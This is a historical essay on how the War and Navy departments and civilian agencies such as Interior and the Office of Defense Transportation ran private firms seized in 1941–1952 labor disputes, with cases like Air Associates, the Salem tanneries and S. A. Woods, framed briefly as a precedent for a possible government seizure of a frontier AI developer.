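# Military and civilian agencies as operators of seized firms in the United States

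## What did it mean for a federal agency to operate a seized firm?

Between 1941 and 1952 Presidents Franklin D. Roosevelt and Harry S. Truman ordered federal agencies to take over dozens of private businesses, from a single foundry in North Carolina to the country's railroads. Most of the orders followed a labor dispute that had stopped production, or was about to, while the country was at war or arming for one. Seizure here meant that the government temporarily possessed and controlled a private business while its shareholders kept ownership. Each order named an operating agency, the department or office that would be in charge of the business until its owners got it back. This was often the War Department, which ran the Army, or the Navy Department. Other orders named civilian agencies, such as the Interior Department for coal, the Commerce Department for a mail-order retailer and later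 for steel, or the Office of Defense Transportation, created in 1941 to coordinate railroads, trucks and other domestic transport during the war.

In the 1940s, military and civilian agencies each ran a few of the same seized firms and industries, which allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of operator. The comparison may be useful today, because a government that seized a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would also have to choose between a military and a civilian agency to run it. But "operating" a firm in the 1940s often involved rather little, so any comparison has to start with what the agencies did.

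### How a dispute reached the president

Shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, union and business leaders agreed that there would be no strikes or lockouts for the rest of the war. This took away each side's usual way to break a deadlock, so in January 1942 Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board to settle disputes that bargaining could not. The Board had twelve members, four each from labor, employers and the public. Labor Department conciliators tried to resolve each dispute first. If they failed, the Board heard the case and ordered a settlement.

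Two of the Board's policies provoked much of the resistance. Employers objected to maintenance of membership, a contract rule requiring union members to stay in the union until the contract ended. Unions objected to the wage ceiling of July 1942, which limited most increases to about 15 percent, the rise in the cost of living between January 1941 and May 1942.

The Board could not enforce its own orders or get a court to enforce them. It could report defiance to the president, but Willcox and Landis (1948) point out in *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* that these reports were only advisory. The courts would not review the reports either, so an employer who thought an order wrong could not appeal in court. Seizure gave the government a way to enforce the orders. In his opinion in the 1952 steel case (reprinted by FindLaw), Justice Felix Frankfurter described it as a separate power of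 the president, needed only when the Board reported that it had failed.

The agency's task differed a good deal depending on whether the employer had refused the government's terms (management noncompliance) or the union or workers had (labor noncompliance). After a strike, the agency had to get people back to work, and the employer was usually glad to help. When the employer had refused, the plant might be running normally, but the agency had to impose terms on managers who did not want them.

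The Board disposed of some 17,650 dispute cases during the war, and well under one percent of them ended in a seizure. Railroad disputes went instead to emergency boards under the Railway Labor Act, but they could also end in a seizure if a party rejected the emergency board's recommendation.

Roosevelt made his first seizures without citing any statute that authorized them. On June 25, 1943, after a wave of coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act (also called the Smith-Connally Act) over his veto. The Act authorized the president to seize plants useful to the war and froze wages and conditions in seized plants unless the Board approved a change. It also made it a crime to urge a strike in a seized plant, though individual workers could still quit. The power to make new seizures under the Act ended on December 31, 1946, when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities, and the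 power to keep running plants already seized ended on June 30, 1947.

### From the executive order to the return

Willcox and Landis use Roosevelt's September 1944 order seizing the Cleveland Graphite Bronze Company as their example of the standard order. It authorized and directed a named official to take possession of the plant and any other company property the official needed. The official was "to operate or to arrange for the operation of the plants and facilities," and could hire workers, exercise the company's contractual rights and sell its products. Taken alone, these provisions gave the official power over the entire business. In most orders, a later paragraph returned much of that power to the management by requiring the official to permit it "to continue with its managerial functions to the maximum degree possible." The presidents left that paragraph out when the employer's own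 defiance had caused the seizure.

A seizure could happen within a day. Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker in Bendix, New Jersey, had two strikes in 1941 while its managers refused to cooperate with the mediation board that preceded the War Labor Board. According to Fairchild and Grossman's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959), the War Department recommended seizure on October 30, the president ordered it within hours, and Colonel Roy M. Jones, head of the Air Forces' eastern procurement district, took possession the next morning. *Time* reported 2,100 soldiers at the gates, with machine guns and fixed bayonets.

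That was much more force than usual. At a typical plant seized during the war, the government put up a flag and placards announcing its control, and stationed a few officers there for the first days. These measures and an appeal to patriotism were usually enough to bring strikers back.

The agency next had to decide who would manage the firm, and it usually kept the existing managers. In many cases the Secretary of War or of the Navy appointed the company's own president, or another of its executives, as government manager. The coal regulations made this arrangement explicit, with a company officer serving as operating manager for the United States while keeping his company job. When the Office of Defense Transportation took over trucking firms in 1944, it let a reluctant firm formally protest an instruction for which it did not want to take responsibility. The instruction then lapsed for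 that firm until the federal manager specifically ordered it. The government could also dismiss managers who would not cooperate and bar them from the premises. At Air Associates, the War Department instead pressed the board of directors to replace the top management, and the directors reluctantly did so.

Workers normally kept the terms of employment they had on the day of seizure. They kept their social security and accident coverage and their union rights, except the right to strike, and they did not become civil servants. The agency could ask the War Labor Board to change wages or conditions, and it had to follow the Board's decision. If the employer had defied a Board order, the agency put the order into effect at once.

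An agency could impose new terms of employment at a plant it was operating, but it could not make the employer keep them after it left. Appendix II of Frankfurter's 1952 opinion is a table of past seizures, and the legible copy at Justia shows eleven labor seizures in which a change in terms applied only during government possession. At Hughes Tool in Houston, for example, maintenance of membership lasted only as long as the government stayed, which was nearly a year.

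A seized plant still ran largely on the company's money. Sales revenue paid for wages and supplies, and if a Board order included back pay, the agency could pay it from the plant's net operating income. According to the labor economist Edwin Witte, whose account Willcox and Landis follow, owners generally kept any profit earned during a seizure, while the government bore any loss. The government could also support a firm through its contracts. Air Associates was so weak financially that it might not have been able to meet the union's wage demands, so the government gave it advance payments on its Army and Navy contracts.

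Willcox and Landis thought the treatment of profits was indefensible outside wartime. Workers who could not strike were earning money for the employer they were still bargaining with, and the employer had little reason to settle. Willcox and Landis quote Virginia's highest court, which had made the same point in 1947 about a ferry company that the state had seized. The court said the company would be in no hurry to take its boats back if it could collect all the profits and carry none of the risk.

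Seizure ended with a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that gave the date and hour. Where the Army had been in charge, the company signed a release of its claims when the Army withdrew. Some orders set a condition for returning the firm. Roosevelt (1944) ordered the Secretary of War to take over a group of Toledo companies, including the carmaker Willys-Overland, and to return them within 60 days of finding that the plants had recovered their earlier efficiency. The Army returned them in two days.

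Air Associates took longer to return. The company and the union signed a contract on December 26, 1941, and the War Department handed the plant back three days later. By then, an aide to the Secretary of War had recommended leaving at the end of the month with or without a contract, because the country had entered the war and the Department had other work to do.

Willcox and Landis concluded that wartime seizure was usually "little more than a formal gesture," enough to bluff or coax both sides into carrying on. In 1946, for example, the federal railroad manager ordered the companies to "continue operations in the usual and ordinary manner." Their conclusion fits best where labor was the side refusing to comply. When the employer refused, the agency often had to take real control, and Willcox and Landis name three well-known exceptions of this kind: the retailer Montgomery Ward, the S. A.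 Woods Machine Company in Boston, and the Toledo, Peoria and Western Railroad. We can learn little about whether soldiers or civilians make better operators from seizures in which the old managers ran everything, so most of the usable evidence comes from the minority of cases in which somebody resisted.

### Which agencies held what

Appendix II does not list the operating agency. The agencies in the table below come mainly from Willcox and Landis, who list the major exceptions to the usual choice of the War or Navy Department. The first row covers everything else, so it probably includes a few plants that went to other civilian offices. The lengths are calculated from the dates in the appendix, using the last date where plants were returned in batches.

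| Operating agency | What it held | Seizures | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and Navy departments, chiefly | Factories, shipyards, refineries, local utilities and transit | 40 | 1941–46 | Median about two and a half months; range two days to three years |
| War Department (from 1947, Department of the Army) | National railroads three times, the Rock Island line once | 4 | 1943–44, 1948, 1950–52 | Three weeks, two months, and twice nearly two years |
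| Office of Defense Transportation | Railroads, trucking, city transit, tugboats | 11 | 1942–46 | Median just under three months; range nine days to three and a half years |
| Interior Department | Coal mines | 6 | 1943–47 | Median about six months; range seven weeks to thirteen months |
| Commerce Department | Montgomery Ward's Chicago facilities | 1 | April–May 1944 | Two weeks |
| Agriculture Department | Meatpacking plants | 1 | January–May 1946 | Seven weeks to four months |

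Each plant, group of plants or industry that the government took in a single labor dispute counts as one seizure, however many orders the government needed. By this rule there were 63 seizures, with the soft-coal and hard-coal seizures of spring 1945 counted separately. The steel seizure of 1952 would be the 64th, but the appendix omits it because it was the case before the Court. The Court ended the Commerce Department's possession after less than two months.

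Other sources give different totals, mostly because writers count different things. Frankfurter's own opinion mentions twelve seizures by Roosevelt before the War Labor Disputes Act, but only eight grew out of labor disputes. The other four had causes such as inefficient management, a state power project in default on its federal loan, and apparent bribes to procurement officers. An article reposted by the consulting firm WestExec gives a figure of more than four dozen labor seizures during the Second World War, which roughly matches the appendix, where 51 of the 63 began before Japan's surrender in August 1945.

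How long a seizure lasted depended heavily on who was refusing what, so the last column is not a ranking of agencies. When workers at Cleveland's electric company struck in January 1945, the stoppage ended the next day, when the government arrived, and the company had its plant back two days later. At S. A. Woods there was no strike, but the employer would not accept maintenance of membership, and the government stayed for three years. Cudahy Brothers, a Wisconsin meatpacker, also had no stoppage and remained in government hands for almost nine months. As long as a company kept refusing the terms, the agency had no obvious moment to leave. Some cases don't fit this pattern. A Brooklyn ironworks with no strike was returned in under three weeks, while the machine shops of San Francisco, where a union opposed overtime, were held for thirteen months.

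The Agriculture Department was an unusual operator. It was neither a military buyer nor a transport office, and it took over firms only once, in January 1946, when the war was over and a strike had closed much of the meatpacking industry. The strike continued for a few days after the seizure. Plants then went back to their owners as each company accepted a wage increase that a fact-finding board had recommended. A single case with so little conflict is weak evidence, but it shows that a civilian department with no record of running seized firms could hold a large industry for some weeks without disaster.

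### Legitimacy, expertise and cooperation

Legitimacy, one of three yardsticks for comparing the agencies, means acceptance by the courts, Congress and the public. The wartime seizures did well in the courts. Owners or workers contested the validity of only six of the 63, and most of the lawsuits concerned consequences, such as who owed what to whom. The low number is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks, because many owners lost nothing by a seizure that left them in charge and ended a strike, and so had little reason to sue. Support in Congress was less steady. It granted the seizure power in 1943, let it expire, and in 1947 voted down a proposal to let presidents use seizure in peacetime emergencies.

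Expertise here means knowledge of the business. Willcox and Landis argued that in future an outsider with no ties to either side should replace the top executive and take actual control. But they granted that executives had some reason to doubt whether an official could make a large company's more delicate decisions, especially an official who would soon be gone. They tentatively suggested limiting the official to decisions needed for current operation. The Air Associates case gives some support to the executives' doubts. Production returned to normal soon after the Army arrived, yet within three months of the handover the company was behind schedule again under its new president, and it improved only when the old management regained control in April 1942. Those managers' obstinacy had brought on the seizure, so knowing how to make aircraft parts evidently did not make them willing to deal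 with a union.

Cooperation here means what workers and managers did once the government was in charge, not what they said about it. Witte wrote that wartime strikers always went back to work under seizure, except for the hard-coal miners in 1945. They did not always go back promptly. In about a dozen of the 63 seizures, the appendix lists a stoppage that continued or broke out again after the government took possession. Managers could also withhold their work, and the government had less power to stop them than the wording of its orders suggests. It could dismiss a few executives, but Willcox and Landis thought that if a large part of the management refused to follow orders, the plant would have to shut down, just as it would if the workers stayed home.

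## How did presidents choose which agency would run a firm?

The president could choose a different operating agency for each seizure. The related power to requisition private property for defense had a more defined procedure. According to *Requisitioning to OPM*, a TIME article from the autumn of 1941, six agencies could start a requisition, among them the Treasury, Agriculture, War and Navy departments. The Office of Production Management then had to approve it and decide which agency needed scarce materials most. For seizures over labor disputes, we have to infer the reasons from the statutes, the orders and the War Department's complaints about its assignments. An agency might get a firm because the law named its head, it bought what the firm made, it knew the industry, it could move fast, it was not the military, or nobody else would do the job or do it well.

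### The officer named in the law

The table draws on Appendix I of Frankfurter's opinion in the steel case (Justia's copy), which summarizes the statutes that authorized seizure from the Civil War to 1951. The entry for section 9 of the 1940 draft act follows the act's own wording, because Frankfurter's summary of that section mentions only the president.

| Statute | Who could act | What the government could take |
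|---|---|---|
| Railroad and Telegraph Act, 1862 | The president, who could put staff under military control | Railroads and telegraph lines |
| National Defense Act, 1916, section 120 | The president through the head of any department, with the Army Ordnance Department as operator | Plants able to make Army supplies whose owners refused an order |
| Army appropriations act, 1916 | The president through the Secretary of War | Any transportation system, in time of war |
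| Naval Emergency Fund Act, 1917 | The president | Factories, including those producing for the Navy |
| Emergency Shipping Fund Act, 1917, amended 1918 | The president | Shipbuilding plants, and street railroads that carried their workers |
| Food and Fuel Act, 1917 | The president; for coal and coke, through an agency of his choice | Factories, mines, packing houses and oil pipelines |
| Joint resolution of July 1918 | The president | Telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems |
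| Federal Water Power Act, 1920 | The president | Federally licensed dams and power plants |
| Communications Act, 1934, amended 1942 | The president, through any department | Communications stations and equipment |
| National Defense Act, 1940, section 8(b) | The Secretary of the Navy, under the president's direction | Plants the Secretary thought necessary for defense |
| Selective Training and Service Act, 1940, section 9 | The president through the heads of the War and Navy departments | Plants that refused or failed to fill a government order |
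| War Labor Disputes Act, 1943, section 3 | The president through any department or agency | Plants and mines useful to the war where a labor dispute interrupted work |
| Revenue Act of 1943, Title VIII | The president, on section 9's terms | Plants that refused a price set by a department |
| Selective Service Act, 1948 | The president | Plants that failed to fill orders for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission |
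| Defense Production Act, 1950, amended 1951 | The president | Equipment, materials and facilities needed for defense; land and buildings through the courts |

The 1916 Army appropriations act tied seizures most plainly to one department, because it required the president to act through the Secretary of War. Willcox and Landis note that Congress put the seizure provision in the middle of a long spending bill and meant it mainly for moving troops and war supplies. The provision also allowed "such other purposes connected with the emergency as may be needful or desirable." Acting through the Secretary of War did not quite mean that the Army had to run the trains. When Woodrow Wilson used the act in December 1917, he took the railroads through the Secretary of War and then put a civilian, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, in charge of operating them.

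Section 9 of the 1940 draft act grew out of military purchasing. It let the services place compulsory orders with manufacturers and let the government seize a plant "upon a failure to comply" (Statutes at Large). This suited cases where a firm turned down an Army contract, but not cases where a firm wanted to fill its orders and had no workers.

The War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943 removed both limits. It extended section 9 to struck plants and mines whose products were required for the war or merely "useful in connection therewith," and it let the president act "through such department or agency of the Government as he may designate." The first labor seizure under the act came ten weeks later, when *Executive Order 9375* (Roosevelt, 1943) gave a Brooklyn ship-repair firm, the Atlantic Basin Iron Works, to the War Shipping Administration, the civilian agency that ran the merchant fleet.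 The service departments still got most factories. In April 1944, for example, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9435* cited section 9 in giving the Navy a Connecticut manufacturer, Jenkins Brothers.

In practice, the law limited the president's choice less than the table might suggest. Roosevelt cited no seizure statute for his labor seizures before the 1943 act, so no such statute dictated which agency he chose, yet he still divided the seizures among the War, Navy and Interior departments and the Office of Defense Transportation. After June 1943, he could choose any agency.

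Roosevelt also seems to have found a way for a civilian office to use the power that the 1916 act gave to the Secretary of War. When the Office of Defense Transportation took over Midwestern trucking firms in August 1944, he cited the 1916 act, section 9, and the First War Powers Act of 1941, which let him move functions from one agency to another. The 1941 act may have allowed the civilian office to use the Secretary's power. But Roosevelt had cited the same three laws eight days earlier, when he gave Philadelphia's transit system to the Army, which did not need the 1941 act to use that power. His lawyers may simply have been listing every authority they could find.

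The statutes constrained Truman more. By May 1948 he could no longer make new seizures under the War Labor Disputes Act, so he took the railroads under the 1916 act and named the Secretary of the Army to run them. Willcox and Landis considered this weak authority because the act applied only "in time of war," and the country was still at war only because it had not yet signed the peace treaties.

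### The agency that needed the goods

In 1941 an agency's procurement interest, its need for what a firm made, was a legal as well as a practical reason to put that agency in charge of the firm. Roosevelt's three seizure orders that year cited the companies' government contracts and the government property on their premises instead of a statute. That property was machinery, materials and unfinished work at North American Aviation in California, and it included the ships under construction at the Federal Shipbuilding yard in New Jersey. A department that had placed the contracts and owned some of the property in the plant had an obvious claim to run it.

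The Army's need for parts explains both why it took over the Air Associates plant and why it was willing to leave. The company held about $1,445,000 in Army contracts and also had substantial Navy work. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* recounts that Air Forces representatives first warned the company it would lose its contracts unless things improved. The Air Forces then found, to their surprise, that they could not move the orders elsewhere quickly, and they pressed for seizure. By late December they had concluded that other suppliers were available, which was one of the reasons for handing the plant back.

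The reason for the choice of agency is even clearer in a case with no labor dispute. In December 1943, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9400* (Federal Register, 1943) authorized the Navy to take a Los Angeles shipyard because the company had not performed its Navy contracts satisfactorily.

Two meatpacking seizures offer a rough test of whether presidents chose an agency for its need for the goods or its knowledge of the industry. In December 1944, *Executive Order 9505* (Roosevelt, 1944) gave the Secretary of War the Wisconsin packer Cudahy Brothers, on the ground that the war effort required its meat or could use it. A little over a year later, Truman gave much of the packing industry to the Agriculture Department. Agriculture presumably knew as much about meat in 1944 as in 1946, but the Army had millions of soldiers to feed in 1944 and far fewer after the war. Two seizures cannot settle the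 question, but the change of operator fits the Army's needs better than Agriculture's expertise.

### Specialist agencies and the Army's speed

Knowledge of the industry seems to have mattered where a civilian agency already dealt with it daily. The Interior Department got the coal mines, and its Solid Fuels Administration issued the rules for running them. Transport usually went to the Office of Defense Transportation. The War Shipping Administration had a similar connection with a yard that repaired ships. No civilian agency had as clear a connection with tanneries, textile mills or machine shops, and these usually went to the War or Navy Department.

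The Army could also move quickly because it already had procurement officers around the country. It took over Air Associates overnight, for example. In the foreword to *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, Major General R. W. Stephens described the wartime Army as a far more efficient administrative machine than any other the president had. Stephens was not a neutral judge, since he was the Army's chief of military history, but the presidents' choices suggest that they often agreed with him.

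Speed is a weaker reason for choosing the Army than it looks, because a president could use soldiers without making the Army the operator. Willcox and Landis found that seizure orders required the Army or other agencies to protect the property and the employees who returned to work. They cite a 1945 order covering trucking firms around Chicago, which the Office of Defense Transportation ran. The Army also physically helped the Commerce Department at Montgomery Ward.

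### Why the War Department objected

The War Department's policy was to oppose the seizure of plants that made nothing it needed, and it argued that if the government had to take them, a civilian agency should do it. Between November 1943 and December 1944 it tried hard but failed to avoid three such seizures: the leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts; a group of textile mills in Fall River, Massachusetts; and Montgomery Ward.

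The War Department made its fullest arguments in the last of these disputes. It contended that a military takeover of a retailer would be an improper intrusion into civilian and economic life. It feared losing prestige when it needed the public's full confidence. It also thought that diverting troops from their main task would hurt morale while combat needs were serious. The reluctance to look like a military government therefore came from the military itself, and there is little sign that it influenced Roosevelt much. He followed the department's advice once, when he gave Montgomery Ward to the Commerce Department in the spring of 1944. That seizure went badly, and officials cited it against the War Department when it objected again in December.

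The War Department had also weakened its case against taking the tanneries. When it seized the S. A. Woods Machine Company in August 1942, Acting Secretary of War Robert Patterson declared that no company or union could defy the War Labor Board with impunity. Woods made shells for the Army, so the seizure served the Army's procurement needs as well as the Board's authority. But if defying the Board justified seizure, it was hard to explain why the Army should take over a shell plant and not a tannery. Later in the war the Ordnance Department repeatedly proposed ending the Woods contract because it could get shells more cheaply elsewhere. Patterson and the Army's labor staff kept the contract going, partly because they thought closing the plant would damage the government's labor policy. By then the War Department was holding a plant partly to support labor policy, which was much the same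 purpose it had objected to serving at the tanneries.

The government used the draft in a similar way. The civilian War Manpower Commission had no effective way to keep people in essential jobs, so in December 1944 James Byrnes, who headed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, had draft boards call up men under thirty-eight who left such jobs without permission. The Army received more than 12,000 men it had not asked for, few of them physically fit to serve. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Patterson would have preferred a national service law and accepted the program grudgingly. In both cases a civilian body could not enforce its own rule, and the Army had to supply the penalty because it could at least compel people to act.

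### The Salem tanneries

The Salem tanneries processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. The dispute was between two groups of workers, not between workers and employers. The workers' union belonged to the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the two large union federations. In August 1943 some skilled workers left it and formed an independent union. Frequent strikes followed, and on September 18 the dispute went to the War Labor Board.

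Several weeks later two members of the independent union lost their jobs. Whether the company had discharged them or only laid them off was in dispute. The independent union called a strike at once. The Board ordered the strikers back to work. The union refused to comply unless the two men were reinstated, and the Board rejected that condition. On November 17 the Board referred the case to Roosevelt as a direct and flagrant challenge to government policy. The union ignored a personal appeal from the president.

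Roosevelt's order was dated November 20, and the War Department took possession on November 24, against its wishes. Of the thirty or so associated tanneries in the area, the government seized only the thirteen that were on strike. When these reopened on November 26, the day after Thanksgiving, 82 percent of the workforce reported.

The managers cooperated, so the Army's main problem was what to do about the two unions. It asked the Board for temporary instructions rather than opening negotiations. These barred the independent union from recruiting members or collecting dues on the premises, and everyone accepted them for the time being. In early December the independent union joined the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the CIO's older rival. The War Department expected this to make the union more responsible and took the opportunity to give the plants back on December 13, without waiting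 for the Board's final decision.

In mid-January 1944, the Board ordered the companies to reinstate the two workers, which it had refused to promise in November, and scheduled new union elections for the end of the year. Both sides protested, but nobody struck. The seizure had left the Board to decide who was right about the two dismissals, but established that the strikers must go back to work first. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* credits the seizure with clearing the air and making it plain that another strike could lead to prosecutions.

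In a memo of December 2, 1943, while the Army still held the tanneries, John Ohly of the Army's Labor Branch analyzed a Colonel Pratt's recommendations for handling the tannery workers. Ohly wrote that the Army told outsiders its main aim was to maintain production, but in fact "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such." It cared about production because the tanneries had to keep running if the government was to uphold its ban on wartime strikes and the War Labor Board's orders.

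The memo is good evidence, because Ohly wrote it for the files during the seizure and contradicted his own department's public position, but it is still an insider's view. Ohly later wrote a long history of the Army's wartime seizures, published as *Industrialists in olive drab*, and Fairchild and Grossman rely on it heavily. Much of what we know about the Army's reluctance therefore comes from the office that was reluctant. The basic facts of the case still support Ohly's explanation, since the government is unlikely to have badly needed leather for pocketbooks during a world war.

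Roosevelt also cited no statute for the Salem seizure, although the War Labor Disputes Act had been in force for five months. To use the act, he would have had to find that the strike unduly impeded the war effort, and his lawyers may have hesitated to make that claim about pocketbook leather. The public could not read the seizure order, *Possession of leather manufacturing plants located in Salem, Peabody, and Danvers, Mass* (1943), until December 21, eight days after the owners got their plants back. The Federal Register printed it that day on the same page as the order that ended the seizure, *Relinquishing possession of leather manufacturing plants located in Salem, Peabody, and Danvers* (1943).

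### The Fall River mills

On February 7, 1944, less than two months after leaving Salem, Massachusetts, the Army seized seven struck textile mills in Fall River. These mills produced only for the civilian luxury trade, although others in the city made netting and insect cloth for the military. The War Department again argued that a civilian agency should run the seized mills, but it was again overruled.

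This too was a case of labor noncompliance. The mills had a long history of bad labor relations, and the dispute was over seniority, the rules that give longer-serving workers a better claim to jobs. The strike began on December 13 and continued until February 14, a week after the Army arrived. The Army returned the mills on February 28, when the parties agreed on seniority provisions along the lines the War Labor Board had recommended.

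For Fall River, Roosevelt did cite the War Labor Disputes Act. Luxury cloth was no more obviously a war product than pocketbook leather, so the goods do not explain why he relied on the act in February but not in November. The act's wording was loose enough to cover a plant that could make something useful to the war, whatever it was making at the time. Perhaps the lawyers had become more comfortable with that reading.

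The Army took over both the tanneries and the cloth mills, although it had no use for their products, had no special knowledge of either trade and did not want the job. It was most likely chosen because it had become the operator of last resort. No agency like the Interior Department was ready to take a tannery or a cloth mill, and by late 1943 the War Department had been taking over plants for more than two years.

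### Rule or improvisation

The choices were not random. A department that bought a factory's output usually got the factory, and coal always went to Interior.

But these were habits more than rules, and presidents dropped them when other concerns seemed more pressing. The White House let the Army's lack of interest in a firm decide the matter once, at Montgomery Ward, and reversed itself within the year. The national railroads went to the Army in 1943, to the Office of Defense Transportation in 1946 and to the Army again in 1948. Willcox and Landis concluded from the 1948 seizure that the government had prepared no plan for such an emergency, despite its wartime experience. Truman's order closely followed a wartime one, apart from the names and dates.

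The economist John Blackman studied 71 presidential seizures, going back to Lincoln's, and found somewhat more order. According to Ragan's (1968) review of his book, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes*, administrative standards developed over time from statutes, opinions of attorneys general and Supreme Court decisions. These standards covered how to use the seizure power responsibly once the government had taken away the right to strike, so presidents could have followed them and still improvised a good deal in choosing which agency would run a firm.

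The way presidents chose also affects any comparison of the agencies' results, because the difficulty of the cases varied with the operator. Civilian agencies mostly received industries they already supervised. The Army received plants whose output it needed, which it had strong reason to run well, but also plants that no other agency was in a position to run. At Salem and Fall River, the Army had willing managers, and most of the strikers soon came back. At Montgomery Ward, which it took over in December 1944, it faced an employer that had already worn out Commerce Department officials.

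## How did the Army and the Navy run the plants they took?

The Army and the Navy ran seized plants under nearly identical legal terms. *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944), which gave the Army the Toledo plants, closely resembles *Executive Order 9639* (Truman Library), which gave the Navy a large group of oil refineries a year later. The Navy's order differed slightly in letting the secretary set conditions for keeping the managers on. Differences in how the services ran the plants therefore came mostly from the officers they sent and the condition of the plants they received.

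### The Army's procedure

At each plant, an officer called the War Department representative took charge, and a labor officer dealt with the workforce. The Industrial Personnel Division in Washington, part of the Army Service Forces, the Army's supply command, worked out what the labor officer should do. The division included John Ohly's Labor Branch.

How much these officers did themselves depended mainly on the plant's managers. If the managers refused to cooperate, the Army could replace them, bring in another company, or use its own people to handle labor relations. If the managers stayed on as the Army's agents, the Army remained responsible for what they did. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* describes repeated trouble over where the Army's job ended and the company's began.

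The Army first had to establish what the terms of employment were. The War Labor Disputes Act required it to keep the existing terms unless they broke a federal law or executive order, or seriously limited production. If the dispute was about those terms, the Army had to change them to fit the War Labor Board's order. But the Board wrote its orders in general language, expecting the union and the employer to work out the details, and conditions in the plant had sometimes changed since the Board ruled. The Army had to turn the order into specific rules, often after asking the Board questions. If the managers still refused to comply, the Army published a written statement of the terms.

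Managers and unions both tried to use the Army for their own ends. After a strike, managers saw a chance to punish its leaders, tighten discipline or weaken the union. When the employer's refusal had led to the seizure, unions hoped to get rid of unfriendly supervisors and win concessions they had not won in bargaining. In response, the Army stayed out of bargaining as far as it could. It was reluctant to ask the Board for new terms unless both sides wanted them or production required them. When a union applied to the Board on its own, the Army supplied the relevant facts but gave no opinion.

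Individual grievances were harder to avoid, and here the Army's part depended on the plant's existing procedure:

- If the procedure required arbitration, the Army left the case to the company.
- If arbitration was voluntary, the Army told the company to accept it once talks had reached a deadlock.
- If there was no provision for arbitration, Army officers joined the final stage of the talks, but they normally followed the recommendation of an impartial person chosen by a civilian agency.

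The Army intervened more directly over discipline. In the first days of a seizure, some supervisors were eager to punish strikers while they had soldiers to back them up. At some plants the Army therefore required its approval for any serious penalty. It could usually drop this rule once people had calmed down, and workers could still appeal through the ordinary grievance procedure.

The Industrial Personnel Division also had a checklist for leaving a plant, recorded in an August 1945 memo. The labor officer was supposed to see that the union received any dues the company had collected, press both sides to sign a contract, and list the cases still before the Board. He was to explain the withdrawal to local union leaders and urge them to keep the peace. He also recommended when to leave, and the memo suggested the end of a shift if government money was paying for operations and during a shift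 if company money was, presumably so that nobody had to split a shift's wages between two payers. The Army had been seizing plants for four years by then, so the checklist reflects what it had learned and is a poor guide to how it handled its first cases. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* concedes that officers sometimes fell well short of it.

These were rules for keeping the peace between workers and managers. They suited a plant that had competent managers and had lost production only because of a strike, but they helped less when the managers were the problem.

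### North American Aviation and Air Associates

The Army had the least to do at the first plant it took in this period, North American Aviation's aircraft factory in California. A strike had shut the factory, and in June 1941 the Army took it over solely to restart production. The workers returned and production resumed. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* classes the case with the Salem tanneries and the Fall River mills as a seizure directed against a union. The case shows that the Army could end a strike at an important defense plant, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the Army could manage an aircraft factory, because the Army was not trying to reform the company.

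At Air Associates, it was the managers who refused the government's terms. The company had been a small dealer in standard airplane parts and moved into manufacturing and assembly only when the government began buying aircraft in large numbers. In June 1941 the United Automobile Workers narrowly won an election to represent the company's workers, and the managers repeatedly challenged the result.

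Colonel Jones and his staff took direct charge of operations but kept out of the contract talks. They wanted neither side to think the Army was against it, and they thought the people bound by a contract should negotiate it. The new president, whom the directors had installed under pressure from the War Department, agreed to meet the union but was no more willing than his predecessor to grant its demands. The talks lasted until late December, when the company recognized the union as the sole bargaining agent and both sides accepted a wage settlement.

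The seizure therefore achieved much of what the government wanted in labor relations, but less in production. Replacing the old managers did not produce a lasting improvement. The company relapsed after the handover and recovered only when they returned, which suggests that they knew the business better. But the company was also new to manufacturing, and the government's advances and a better arrangement with its main bank creditors may have hidden some of its weaknesses during the seizure. Without output figures, it is hard to say how much of the later recovery was due to the old managers.

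### S. A. Woods and its substitute operator

The Army was in a harder position at the S. A. Woods Machine Company in South Boston. The company had long made woodworking machinery, had added electric motors, and by 1942 was also making shells. In contract talks that year, the union asked for maintenance of membership, arbitration of disputes under the contract, and a way to revise production rates when materials or methods changed. On August 1, the War Labor Board ordered the company to accept all three.

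The company's president, Harry Dodge, refused. HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston*, a podcast episode based largely on Ohly's history and the *Boston Globe*, recounts that he invited the Board to sue him so the courts could decide whether it had the power to give such orders. The Board declined. Patterson appealed to Dodge by telegram, and the governor of Massachusetts tried to persuade him through a state conciliator, but neither succeeded.

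Major Ralph Gow took over on the evening of August 19 with about 200 military police. Gow had graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had been a production manager at the Norton Company before joining the Army. Dodge offered to cooperate if the Army took only the shell plant, the only part of the business involved in the dispute. On instructions from Washington, Gow at first took only that plant and the company's records. The next morning the War Department extended the seizure to the woodworking and motor plants, which Dodge called punitive. By the end of that week, Gow had removed Dodge and the vice president from the plant.

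Gow then had to do much of the work of a head office. The company had decided to end its group insurance, so he negotiated with insurers to keep the workers covered. He arranged for invoices and other papers to carry his name and began looking for someone to direct production. His discussions with the company convinced him and his colleagues that its executives meant to withhold cooperation and prepare a claim for damages.

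The Army could not put pressure on an independent board of directors at Woods, as it had at Air Associates, because Dodge and the vice president held a controlling interest in the company. The Army also had doubts about running the plant itself, which raised legal questions that a private employer would not have faced. It was unsure whether it could impose maintenance of membership on people on the federal payroll, or use federal money for a retroactive raise that the company had already accepted.

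In the autumn of 1942 the Army therefore brought in the Murray Company of Texas, a small manufacturer of cotton-processing machinery. The Ordnance Department chose it after a search, and the Army's labor staff checked its labor record with the national union. The government took the right to use the South Boston property through a condemnation proceeding and transferred that right to Murray. Murray paid rent on the buildings and machinery, bought most of the inventory at cost, and received shell contracts similar to Woods's. It also signed a union contract with the Board's terms and the wage concessions Woods had already made. The troops left in October.

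The arrangement kept the shell plant running for almost three years and gave the workers the terms the Board had ordered. The plant was already in full production when the soldiers arrived. The Board had promised to enforce its order, so the union had not struck.

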